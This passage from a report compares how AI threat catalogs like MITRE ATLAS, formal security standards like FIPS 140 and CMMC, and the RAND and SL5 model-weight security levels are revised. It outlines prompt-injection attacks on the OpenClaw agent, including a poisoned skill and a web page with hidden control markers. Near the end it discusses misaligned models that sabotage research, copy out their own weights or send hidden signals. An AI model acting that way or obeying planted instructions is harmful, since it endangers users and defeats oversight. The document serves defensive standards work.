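With these labels, MITRE can publish a laboratory result immediately as "feasible" and later, when stronger evidence arrives, raise the label by changing one field of the entry. Without them, a catalog's editors would have to either wait for a real attack, which is too late for the first victims, or publish the result next to attacks that criminals already use, where readers may assume it is equally well established.

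OWASP's 2026 ranking deals with the same problem by combining votes and incident counts into one rank, so a reader cannot tell from the rank alone whether an attack has ever happened. ATLAS users can filter the matrix by maturity, so someone writing requirements could, for instance, insist on defenses against realized techniques but ask only for a plan against feasible ones.

The labels describe the evidence for a technique, not how often it is used or how much damage it does. One confirmed attack is enough for "realized", and a technique may stay at "demonstrated" because its victims didn't report the attacks.

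### Monthly releases and the OpenClaw report

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) announced that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. Versions are now named by year and month, as in 2026.05. It is less clear how regularly MITRE has kept to the schedule. In August 2026, EC-Council was still quoting totals that match the May release, so either there were no summer releases, they changed very little, or EC-Council's figures were old.

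The same announcement describes a faster product, the Rapid Response Report, which analyzes a current incident without waiting for the next release. MITRE (2026) published the first one on February 9, on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its users' own systems without continuous human oversight. It covers four incidents, the first from 15 days earlier and the last from six:

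- **January 25:** A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. He or she could read the passwords and keys stored in the configuration file and, by typing instructions into the chat window, gain full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran.
- **January 26:** Researchers put a poisoned "skill", an add-on for the agent, on a public registry. A prompt hidden inside it could make the agent run any code on the user's machine.
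- **February 1:** A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, switch off the user's confirmation step and run commands on the host computer.
- **February 3:** Researchers at HiddenLayer, a security vendor, built a web page with hidden text that imitated OpenClaw's internal control markers. The agent ran the attackers' script, which planted lasting instructions in its future prompts and let them send it new commands from a remote server.

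MITRE attributes all four of these case studies to security researchers, so CyberDefenders' description of ATLAS's case studies as real attacks on real systems is too strong for them. MITRE labels most of the techniques involved as demonstrated. It labels two, the compromise of an agent's software supply chain and exfiltration through the agent's tools, as realized because of attacks elsewhere.

MITRE wrote four case studies from the four incidents and identified seven new techniques. It also graphed the attack paths. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) explains that the team used the graph to find the chokepoints attackers rely on. Prompt injection, invoking the agent's tools and changing its configuration came up most often.

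Mitigations lagged behind the techniques. For three techniques, MITRE listed the mitigation only as "Still Under Investigation": malicious links, escape from the container to the host, and modification of the agent's configuration. The last had been in ATLAS since September.

Where MITRE did recommend defenses, it mostly repeated the same few. For five techniques, it recommended restricting the tools an agent may call while handling untrusted data, and most of its other recommendations concern permissions, human approval or filtering. Vectra AI also cites a estimate by ThreatConnect, another vendor, that about 70 percent of ATLAS's mitigations correspond to security controls that organizations already know. The estimate is rough, but the OpenClaw report is consistent with it. Much of MITRE's advice would have applied to the previous agent too, even though MITRE needed seven new techniques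 to describe what had happened.

### The slower rhythm of ATT&CK

ATT&CK has the same basic structure as ATLAS, and MITRE revises it about twice a year. MITRE's *Version History* lists three major versions in 2018 and three in 2019. Since October 2020, every major version has come out in April or October, up to version 20 on October 13, 2026. Between major versions, MITRE issues minor releases to correct typos and data, usually without adding content.

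ATT&CK is also much larger. Version 20 has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems alone, according to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026). The previous version, released six months earlier, had 222 and 475, so the combined total grew by nine. Some of the new material concerns AI, including a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems.

The net gain understates the editing because MITRE also revises existing entries, and it tracks those revisions with a version number for each entry. A substantial change takes an entry from 1.0 to 2.0, and a smaller one from 1.0 to 1.1. MITRE can also revoke an entry in favor of another or deprecate it without a replacement, and it can reverse that decision. Version 20 of ATT&CK restored a technique for delivering malicious mobile apps that had last appeared in version 11, more than four years earlier.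 MITRE publishes a machine-readable list of changes with each release, so a company can see which of its references need attention.

A twice-yearly schedule leaves time to warn users before a change. In April 2026, version 19 of ATT&CK split the Defense Evasion tactic in two. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month notes that the ATT&CK team had explained its reasons in March and published transition guidance with the release. Users of a monthly catalog would get much shorter notice of such a change, unless the editors held it back for a later release.

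### Contributors and outdated mappings

MITRE relies on outside contributors to keep ATLAS up to date. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for helping with the phase of work that ended in April 2026. Five are banks, which mainly want to defend themselves, but others, including CrowdStrike and Fortinet, sell security products. The collaboration helped produce more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over ten mitigations and over 20 case studies during that phase.

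A vendor that contributes a technique also gives customers a reason to buy a defense against it. Zenity, which also supplied techniques for the first ATLAS update of 2026, told security leaders that the additions signaled "a clear shift in how the industry must think about AI risk". The attacks that vendors contribute may be real, and the maturity labels give readers some protection against exaggeration. Bias is more likely in which attacks get contributed, since vendors study the systems their products protect. A jump in the number of agent techniques therefore reflects what contributors were working on as well as what attackers had invented, so it isn't a reliable measure by itself of how fast the threats are changing.

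The other main burden falls on users. Companies link ATLAS and ATT&CK entries to their detection rules, test plans and internal policies, and have to check those links after each release. In *ATT&CK Sync*, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense acknowledges "widespread difficulties" in keeping internal systems in step with ATT&CK, which had two major releases a year, and offers tools to reduce the work. MITRE keeps a copy of these tools among ATLAS's software projects.

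Even specialists fall behind. Vectra AI's guide covers ATLAS up to February 2026, yet it still lists "LLM Plugin Compromise" under its old name, and its table matching ATLAS to OWASP's LLM list uses the 2023 edition's numbers. The guide recommends reviewing threat models every quarter, which was reasonable when updates came every few months. With monthly releases, a team on that schedule could fall three releases behind.

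MITRE's own catalogs also get out of sync. ATLAS takes most of its tactics from ATT&CK, but its May 27, 2026 release still had Defense Evasion as a single tactic a month after ATT&CK had split it.

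## How formal graded security standards are revised

When a graded standard gets a new edition, manufacturers may have to redesign products, laboratories have to learn new tests, and customers have to decide how long they will accept certificates issued under the old edition. Standards bodies therefore publish new editions rarely, and much of the work starts after publication. By contrast, MITRE can add a technique to ATLAS without causing anyone to lose a certificate.

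### Four standards and their editions

| Standard | What it grades | Levels | Editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) | How thoroughly an evaluator has examined the security of an IT product | 7 | 1999, 2005, 2008–2009, 2022 |
| FIPS 140 | Hardware and software modules that carry out encryption | 4 | 1994 (140-1), 2001 (140-2), 2019 (140-3) |
| IEC 62443-3-3 | Industrial control systems | 4 | 2013 |
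| CMMC | Defense contractors that hold sensitive government information | 3 (originally 5) | January 2020 (1.0), November 2021 (2.0 announced), December 2024 (in force as a regulation) |

Security levels measure different things in different standards. A higher Common Criteria level means that the evaluator collected more evidence, but the product may have no more security features than one at a lower level. The four levels of IEC 62443-3-3 are closer to RAND's, because each assumes an attacker with more skill and resources than the one below. The 2013 edition of IEC 62443-3-3 was still in use more than ten years after its publication.

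The Common Criteria has been revised more often than its ISO edition dates suggest. Between the 2009 and 2022 editions, the governments behind it issued several revisions of their own, the last in 2017. CMMC versions, by contrast, were announced years before the program had legal force. The Department of Defense, which now uses the name Department of War, established the program in 2020, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the U.S. Congress's audit office. The department announced the three-level version in late 2021. The Federal Register (2025), the U.S. government's official journal, dates the proposed rule to December 26, 2023, and the final rule to October 15, 2024, effective December 16. A second rule, which put CMMC into defense contracts, followed in September 2025 after 97 respondents commented on the proposal.

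### From proposal to published standard

ISO and IEC, the two international bodies behind the Common Criteria standard, have national standards bodies as members, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Most of the time limits in their procedure give these bodies a chance to consult companies and officials at home. A new standard normally goes through seven steps:

1. A member proposes the project, and the committee's members vote on it, normally for 12 weeks. The proposal needs a two-thirds majority and several countries willing to send experts.
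2. A working group of those experts writes working drafts. No ballot marks the end of this stage, which makes it hard to predict.
3. The committee's members comment on a committee draft for 8 to 16 weeks, and the working group deals with the comments. A difficult draft may need more than one round.
4. National bodies vote on a draft international standard for 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
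5. If the text then changes in substance, national bodies vote on a final draft for eight weeks. They can accept or reject it but can no longer negotiate the wording.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard.
7. Within five years, national bodies review it and vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it.

An ISO committee can usually start a revision with a resolution instead of an opening ballot. ISO gives each project a target of 18, 24 or 36 months from approval to publication.

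ISO/IEC 27090, a new standard on security threats to AI systems, took longer than that. Its committee began work in 2022, according to the *ISO/IEC 27090* page of ISO27001security, a practitioners' website about the ISO security standards. BSI opened the draft to British comment on April 16, 2025 (*Draft ISO/IEC 27090 Cybersecurity*, 2025), and the German enquiry closed 12 weeks later, on July 9 (DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090*, 2025). The catalog of ISS, the Serbian standards body, shows that ISO registered the final draft on March 12, 2026 (*ISO/IEC FDIS 27090*, 2026) and published the standard on October 14 (*ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, 2026).

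The experts took roughly three years to reach a draft for the national vote, and the remaining steps took another 18 months. The two formal ballots took only about 20 weeks of those 18 months. Shorter ballots would save little because most of the time goes into writing, answering comments, editing and waiting. ISO27001security expected publication in mid-2026 when the text was still a draft international standard, but the schedule slipped near the end.

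According to ISO27001security's blog post *AI security standard 27090*, an ISO standard normally takes three years or more because of the effort of getting everyone involved to agree on something worth publishing.

### The move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3

Before a product can be certified against a published edition of a standard, someone has to write the test methods and an accredited laboratory has to apply them to the product. For FIPS 140, NIST and its Canadian counterpart run a joint validation program that checks the laboratories' results.

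A vendor first hires a laboratory. NIST's *IUT List* includes modules at this stage, but the program has no detailed information about them and doesn't know when a report will arrive. After the laboratory submits its report, the module moves to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. According to that list, the laboratory must then pay a fee before the module can enter review, and the program assigns reports to reviewers as resources become available. Questions go back and forth, so the vendor, the laboratory or the program may be responsible for a delay.

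All of this had to start again for the 2019 edition. The dates from 2020 onward come from the timetable on NIST's September 2020 page, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, except for the final date, which NIST later moved forward by one day.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2001 | NIST issues FIPS 140-2 |
| March 2019 | The U.S. government approves FIPS 140-3 |
| September 22, 2020 | The program starts accepting modules for validation under FIPS 140-3 |
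| September 21, 2021 | Planned end of new submissions under FIPS 140-2 |
| September 21, 2026 | Remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates move to the historical list |

FIPS 140-3 was approved 18 years after the previous edition, and the changeover took another seven and a half years. For one year vendors could choose which edition to certify under, and for five more years federal agencies could still buy modules with either certificate for new systems. According to NIST, agencies may keep modules on the historical list in existing systems but may not put them into new ones. New FIPS 140-3 certificates also expire, normally after five years.

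Encryption Consulting, a vendor, says the new edition kept the four levels, adopted an international standard as its base, updated the software requirements and added tests at the higher levels for non-invasive attacks. In these attacks, an attacker works out a secret key without opening the device, for instance by measuring its power use. Researchers had published a powerful form of this attack in 1999, two years before FIPS 140-2 came out. Manufacturers could defend against it in the meantime, and smart card makers had good reason to, but customers couldn't tell from a FIPS 140-2 certificate whether those defenses worked.

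The queue for certificates was a persistent problem. NIST reported a "significant backlog" in September 2020, before the first FIPS 140-3 submissions, and again in June 2022. In July 2026, two months before the old certificates lost their active status, FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for U.S. agencies, counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratories. FedRAMP let cloud providers whose new module was still waiting either switch to it early and record the missing certificate as a risk, or keep the old module and record that as a risk.

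NIST warned buyers that the choice of FIPS 140-3 modules might remain limited for several years. It also offers interim validations, which last two years instead of five. The queue is so long that if NIST issued a new edition every two years, many vendors' certificates would be out of date when they arrived. Testing time therefore limits how often NIST can usefully revise the standard.

### Why CMMC still uses a text from 2020

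CMMC takes most of its requirements from NIST SP 800-171, a document on protecting sensitive government information in contractors' systems. *Closing the Gaps*, a summary by the accounting firm BDO, describes the three levels. Contractors at Level 1 hold only basic contract information and assess themselves every year. Level 2 requires an outside assessment against Revision 2 of SP 800-171. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from a companion document, and DoD does the assessment itself. DoD's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards* describes Level 3 as protection against advanced persistent threats.

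Revision 2 dates from February 2020. NIST released Revision 3 on May 14, 2024, but assessors still use Revision 2 because the department intervened just before the release. *A Sigh of Relief*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes a standard clause in defense contracts that obliged contractors to implement whichever version was "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued". Under that wording, a company bidding for a contract advertised on May 15 would have had to meet requirements published the day before.

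On May 2, the department therefore issued a class deviation, an order to depart from the usual wording of a clause, which fixed the requirement at Revision 2. The department's stated aim was "a more deliberate transition", according to Crowell & Moring's *Miss Me with Rev 3, Says DoD*. Guidance from the contractor Lockheed Martin, *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 DOD Class Deviation*, calls the change to Revision 3 a significant undertaking for the industry and says the order stays in force until the department rescinds it.

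Rescinding the order would not be enough, because the CMMC regulation also refers to Revision 2. To change the regulation, the department has to repeat formal rulemaking, with a proposal, public comments and a final rule. It also needs a new scoring method, because Revision 3 has 97 requirements, arranged differently from the 110 in Revision 2. Smithers' *Whatever Happened to NIST SP 800-171r3* adds that assessors depend on a matching NIST guide to know what evidence to look for. The final CMMC rule appeared five months after Revision 3, but the public had commented on a proposal built around Revision 2.

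As a result, contractors in November 2026 were still working to a text nearly seven years old. The delay will continue after the next rule because, according to BDO, a certificate stays with its revision for the full three-year cycle. *CMMC Updates*, from the North Carolina business center NCMBC, reports that a proposed government-wide rule is moving toward Revision 3, so contractors that also work for civilian agencies may have to follow both texts.

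Revision 2, from 2020, predates the first OWASP list for LLM applications and contains nothing about prompt injection. It requires contractors to limit access to authorized users and processes acting on their behalf, and to give each only the privileges it needs. An AI agent that reads a contractor's files is such a process. An assessor could therefore object to an agent's excessive permissions under Revision 2, but the standard does not require testing how the agent responds to planted instructions.

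Cost has slowed CMMC further. On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended Phase II of the program, which would have required outside Level 2 assessments for many contracts from November 10. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* cites official estimates that these assessments would affect about 76,000 businesses and cost each between $104,670 and $117,768. The head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing on November 18 that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Other witnesses complained that officials label information as sensitive without good reason, which forces companies to protect more systems than necessary.

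The requirements still applied during the suspension. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* explains that the department still enforces Revision 2 through self-assessments and a few government assessments. The department then received more than 1,100 responses to a request for information. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a more dynamic program that depends less on assessments at a single point in time. In October, the reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was still in place at the November hearing.

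### What users gain from a fixed text

The most obvious benefit of infrequent revision is that grades are easier to compare. A buyer looking at two encryption modules, one validated at Level 3 in 2006 and the other in 2016, knew that both had met the same edition of the standard, FIPS 140-2. If NIST had revised the levels every year, the buyer would have needed to know what changed across ten editions to compare the two. Still, the comparison was limited by what the standard's text required, and two modules with the same level could differ greatly in how well they resisted power measurements.

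Advance notice also lets companies plan. NIST published the 2026 retirement date for FIPS 140-2 certificates six years ahead and kept to it almost exactly, so a manufacturer could schedule a redesign within its normal product cycle. The defense clause had no notice period. It made a contractor's legal duties depend on when NIST published a document, so the department had to suspend its own wording.

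A policy change can hurt companies even when the text of a standard stays the same. CMMC's requirements did not change in July 2026, but companies that had paid for an outside assessment found that their competitors no longer needed one. Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of War Pauses CMMC Phase II Program Requirements* expresses hope that any reform will at least not make them repeat the process. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2 percent of respondents to a survey by Redspin, which employs CMMC assessors, were continuing toward certification or already had it. Redspin takes this as a sign that contractors value independent checks. But many may have spent too much to stop, or have a customer who still requires certification, since only 23.3 percent of the prime contractors surveyed were relaxing the requirement for their suppliers.

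Slow procedures also help win agreement. National bodies are more likely to adopt a standard they have negotiated and voted for, which saves manufacturers from certifying the same product under several national schemes. If a committee published a standard that a large country disliked, that country could write its own rules. OWASP can publish a list that some of its members dislike, because nobody has to follow it.

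### Faster changes within a slow standard

Some official documents change faster than their edition dates suggest. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls for federal systems, with separate selections for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. NIST published Revision 4 in 2013 and Revision 5 in 2020, a typical interval for formal standards, but it now also issues minor releases between revisions. Release 5.1.1, in November 2023, added a control on the servers that manage digital identities, after a two-week comment period. For Release 5.2.0, NIST opened draft changes on software updates to comment on July 22, 2025, and published the release on August 27, about five weeks later.

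NIST kept the burden of these releases small. With 5.1.1, it let organizations already using Revision 5 put off the changes until the next major release. This works well in a catalog from which each agency builds its own security plan, but in a graded standard it would let two organizations hold the same level with different controls, unless the certificate also stated the release.

The FIPS 140 program has a stricter way to make quick changes. The standard requires approved encryption methods, and separate documents determine which methods are approved. NIST keeps a table of methods being phased out, with the last date for submitting modules that use each one and, in some cases, the date on which existing validations move to the historical list. For one old form of the RSA signature method, those dates were August 31 and September 1, 2020. NIST could thus retire a weak method while the 2001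 edition remained in force, without renegotiating the four levels.

That route is fast because the question is narrow. Everyone can identify an encryption method by name, and a laboratory can test whether a module uses it. Even so, a vendor that misses the date can no longer sell its module to agencies for new systems. Defenses against prompt injection have no equivalent list of approved methods. Limits on an agent's permissions would fit this route better because an assessor can check them.

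### Formal standards for AI security

Formal standards bodies now have their first general standards on AI security. ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. According to ISO27001security, it spends about a page on each threat, describing the threat, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. The standard offers guidance and does not award levels, so its purpose is closer to that of OWASP's lists than to that of the Common Criteria.

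During the four years of work on this first edition, OWASP published all three editions of its LLM list. The committee was able to add threats identified after work began, including prompt injection, a term that came into use only in September 2022. A committee can add new material until the final votes, but after publication, users may have to wait years for the next change.

The ISO27001security blog post calls the standard too narrow because it focuses on deliberate attacks and includes little about design flaws, insiders or harm to people outside the organization. It doubts that speed alone explains these gaps, since some of the missing risks were predictable in 2022. OWASP's agentic list does include failures without an attacker, so the complaint is partly about what each group chose to cover.

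ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, moved faster. It published a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 requirements in April 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *ETSI sets global baseline for AI cyber security with new standard* (2025). It then submitted a revised version for approval as a full European standard. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the text of that standard, EN 304 223, lists an approval period from September 8 to December 8, 2025, and publication that December. National bodies had until September 30, 2026, to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Slovenia did so on January 6, 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026).

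ETSI took only eight months to go from specification to European standard. However, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British trade association techUK, notes that the text builds on the British government's code of practice and on earlier guidelines by the British and American cybersecurity agencies. Much of the argument about content had therefore taken place before those eight months began, so they are not directly comparable with ISO's four years.

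ETSI's requirements are broad enough to still apply if the threats change considerably. Developers and operators must design systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks", and must give a system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. The introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but none of the numbered provisions does, so a new injection technique would not make any of them obsolete. Their breadth also means that two assessors could disagree about whether a given chatbot withstands attacks, which is much harder to settle than whether staff installed an update within seven days.

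The same standard, EN 304 223, has a single provision on protecting model weights, which requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential. ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformity, but the standard has no levels, so customers cannot use it to distinguish a company that barely meets the baseline from one that far exceeds it.

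## How the security levels for model weights age and are revised

RAND's five levels for protecting model weights are a research framework, so no committee has to review them on a fixed schedule. They change when researchers publish another report or when another group develops part of the framework, both of which happened in 2026.

### From the interim report to the SL5 standard

RAND published an interim report in 2023 and the final report in May 2024. The following month it corrected the formatting, added acknowledgments, and made one addition to the appendix on attack vectors.

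The SL5 Task Force, a separate nonprofit project founded in March 2025, has since turned the top level into something closer to a formal standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), who wrote version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the Task Force, call it a preliminary draft. The *About* page in a web copy of the standard (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives June 4, 2026 as the date of an update, but the version number is still 0.1.

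The task force works through workshops and expert groups, without the national ballots of an ISO standard. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, about 50 people take part, including decision-makers at AI companies, data center operators and chip suppliers. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer are thanked by name in the draft, though neither necessarily endorses it. Their companies would have to meet the standard, so they know what is practical but also have an interest in how demanding it becomes.

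On July 20, 2026, RAND published a parallel set of security levels by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI models.

| Date | Document | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | RAND's interim report | First version of the research |
| May 2024 | RAND's final report | Five levels and 38 attack vectors |
| June 2024 | The same report, revised | Minor corrections and one addition to an appendix |
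| March 2026 | SL5 standard, version 0.1 | Formal controls for the top level only |
| June 2026 | The same draft, updated | No new version number |
| July 2026 | RAND's levels for algorithmic insights | Five more levels and a list of 44 attack vectors |

Both groups work more slowly than the maintainers of threat catalogs. The task force took a year to produce a partial first draft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held their main expert workshop in May 2025 and published their report 14 months later. They collected more feedback in between, but some of the ratings behind their levels were probably over a year old by publication. MITRE, by comparison, published its OpenClaw report six days after the last of the four incidents it covered.

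### The attacker in the definition and the measures in the benchmark

Each security level has a definition and a benchmark, which age differently. The definition names the attackers a system must stop, which at SL3 are cybercrime syndicates and insiders. The benchmark lists the measures experts think a system currently needs to stop them, such as installing critical updates on personal devices within two days.

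The definitions have lasted well so far. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced RAND's 2024 descriptions of the five attacker classes and the five levels, and wrote new measures for them. They describe the result as a starting point, not a "definitive or permanent standard", and expect to revisit their assessments as AI advances. They also allow a company to reach a level by means other than the benchmark measures, which mainly help to reveal whether a company's security consistently falls short of what experts would expect.

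Suppose a company put every SL3 measure in place in 2024 and has changed nothing since. If criminals have found ways around several of those measures, the company still meets the benchmark but no longer fits the definition. Outsiders can check the measures fairly easily, but checking the definition requires a simulated or real attack by a syndicate. A company will therefore usually claim a level based on its measures, even though the measures, unlike the definition, go out of date.

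The attacker classes have stayed the same, but the list of things to protect has grown. RAND's 2024 levels cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Thiergart and colleagues also cover the models' integrity and availability, research software, and the models' inputs and outputs. An attacker could plant a backdoor through the inputs or train an imitation on the outputs.

The assumption about how models will be used also changed within two years, although the description of the attacker did not. In 2024 RAND assumed that frontier models would normally have to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. The SL5 standard describes a network with no outside connections and no public services. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to earn more by automating research inside the company than by serving customers. The new assumption applies only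 to the top level, and companies that sell access to their best models will still need them online.

The level names have also become less clear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5 and their own ISL1 to ISL5, and use SL for both. They think a company could reasonably aim for WSL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights. A promise to reach "SL4" was clear enough in 2025, but now it could refer to weights or insights.

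### Separate levels for algorithmic insights

An algorithmic insight can be a new model design, a better training method or a cheaper way to run a finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that learned of this method before publication could have used it to improve every model it trained afterward, though the method alone would not have given it a working model.

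Unlike a file of weights, an insight may be in code, slides and several people's heads at once, and an employee can give it away in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base the levels on compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Each level includes RAND's 2024 measures for weights at the same level and adds to them.

| Level | How the company divides knowledge | Examples of other new measures |
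|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Intrusion detection; macros off by default |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Disk encryption; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Documented compartments, each with a list of authorized people | No personal devices for AI research; monitoring for unusual behavior |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Shielded rooms; strict travel rules; no AI coding assistants that run outside the company |
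| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Vetted staff; no remote work on insights; on-site living quarters |

The 20 workshop participants largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about physical protection at the higher ones. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that shielding and soundproofing were worth the cost, while most participants with an intelligence background thought such measures essential against states. The benchmark could therefore change if different experts took part, even if attackers did nothing new.

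Insights also lose value with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Some insights give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks, and others for years. A company may need strong protection for a method this year and none after a competitor publishes it, even if the text of the security level stays the same.

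### The SL5 standard as an overlay on NIST's controls

An overlay adapts controls from a general catalog to one kind of system. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53 because high-security organizations already use that catalog and because an overlay makes it easy to see what is new. For example, one NIST control requires diverse technology in system components but lets each organization decide which components. The SL5 standard specifies the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. Data must pass through at least two of these devices at each connection, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

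The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an overlay with 43 controls in ten of NIST's control families. Ten of the 43 mainly refer to existing NIST supply-chain guidance. Thiergart and colleagues call the overlay partial and say that SL5 will need many more controls, including most of those in existing high-security baselines. Later versions are meant to build on the U.S. Department of Defense's Impact Level 6.

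Much of the standard's physical protection comes from old documents. Its rules on TEMPEST, the protection of equipment against eavesdropping on the signals it gives off, come from a 1992 U.S. government memorandum. Its construction rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, a 2010 directive on rooms for highly sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may call for an updated version of that directive, with additions for AI data centers. But a wall that blocked radio signals in 2010 still blocks them, and newly cataloged prompt injection techniques don't affect it.

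The central measure in the standard is the Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the network that holds the most sensitive models. Each enclave must be in a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it per second. To illustrate with invented numbers, a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days to copy out at one megabit per second. The limit slows an outside hacker, a bribed employee and a disobedient AI model equally, whatever technique they use.

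Limiting the flow of data out of the enclave assumes that the weights are much larger than the results that legitimately leave it, and that assumption could age. If engineers compressed the same model to a quarter of its size, transferring the weights out would take about 46 days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a company would need other controls if the assumption failed. They have not yet settled what the limit should be, and the idea of limiting the flow will probably last longer than any figure they choose.

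### Why the first version is about buildings, chips and staff

The task force says in the standard that it wants frontier AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough time to change a software setting or write a new filter, but not to construct a shielded building or design a chip, so Thiergart and colleagues began with whatever a company has to order or organize years in advance.

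AI accelerators, the specialized chips that run models, are the clearest case. The standard calls for accelerators that can keep the weights secret even from the computer they are installed in. Each accelerator must control its own memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips and reject unsigned code. Chip designers have to include these features before manufacturing begins, so buyers cannot get them by asking after a chip goes on sale. Current products do not go far enough. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a secure part of the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and commercial threat models do not cover physical attacks.

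The buildings need walls, floors and ceilings without gaps. The standard prohibits windows except where safety codes require them, and those must be shielded and impossible to open. Every entrance needs two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow an authorized person in. No wireless device may enter a room that holds protected information. Retrofitting an ordinary office to meet these rules would be difficult, and a company may also need to consider them when choosing a site.

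The standard adopts five sensitivity levels for staff, each with stricter background checks and monitoring than the one below. People at the lowest level are rechecked every 18 months, and those at the highest every 13 months. Only people at the highest level may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be there together. A private company cannot investigate applicants the way a government can, so Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need the higher insight levels to prepare their buildings, staff checks and supply chains early.

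The text of these requirements needs to be stable. If a new edition required more shielding two years after a data center opened, the operator might have to rebuild parts of it. But because of the long lead time, companies have to start before the text is stable. Version 0.1 still leaves open how strong the shielding around server racks must be and whether each enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A company that begins construction now may exceed the final standard or fall short of it. Waiting would remove that risk but could make the company miss the 2028 or 2029 target.

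### What the standard leaves open, including AI agents

Thiergart and colleagues expect to refine the text considerably and say that new evidence may change the requirements. They say the web copy has a feedback form under each control, but they set no interval for new versions, so it is unclear how quickly a comment could lead to a change.

Some of the flexibility is in the controls themselves. Five of the 43 deal with adversarial content, such as poisoned training data and jailbreak attempts. Under these controls, all outside data first enters an area physically separate from the internal systems, where automated detectors quarantine anything suspicious. People then review all the quarantined data, or a sample large enough to show whether the detectors work. The company also records which version of a detector checked each item, so it can recheck old data when detection improves.

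The standard does not specify a detector or set a pass mark, so a better detector can replace an old one without any change to the standard. Thiergart and colleagues consider today's defenses insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and they require companies to invest in research. But the standard gives little detail on how well the screening must work, so two companies could follow the same five controls and differ greatly in what gets through. An assessor could confirm that the separate area exists, but Thiergart and colleagues have yet to work out how anyone would test or certify the detectors.

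The standard is more definite about where AI agents may run their code. Its main example is a company whose models do much of its AI research. Such a model may write an experiment and run it without full human review, but only in a confined environment with limited privileges, outside the Weight Enclaves. Inside an enclave, only tested and signed code may run, and nobody may program interactively. If an agent makes a mistake or follows planted instructions while running such an experiment, it therefore does so outside the enclaves that hold the weights.

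Thiergart and colleagues also describe a misaligned or compromised model that sabotages research, or copies itself out of the network, as a distinct kind of insider threat. Version 0.1 includes no measures specific to misaligned AI because, they say, the defenses against states largely overlap with what is needed. The *Threat Model* page of the June web copy still leaves such measures to later versions. Some existing measures do help. For instance, the racks are shielded partly because an advanced model might send hidden messages by varying the electromagnetic signals from its hardware.

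The weight-security controls also apply when a model tries to send out its own weights, because the limit on outgoing data holds regardless of who starts the transfer. They apply less to sabotage, since a model can quietly falsify the results of an experiment without moving much data or entering a guarded room. None of the 43 controls specifically addresses an agent's memory or the messages between agents, though OWASP's agentic list has a category for each. General controls in later versions may cover some of this, since an agent is also software with an account and permissions.

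### How stable the threats to weights are

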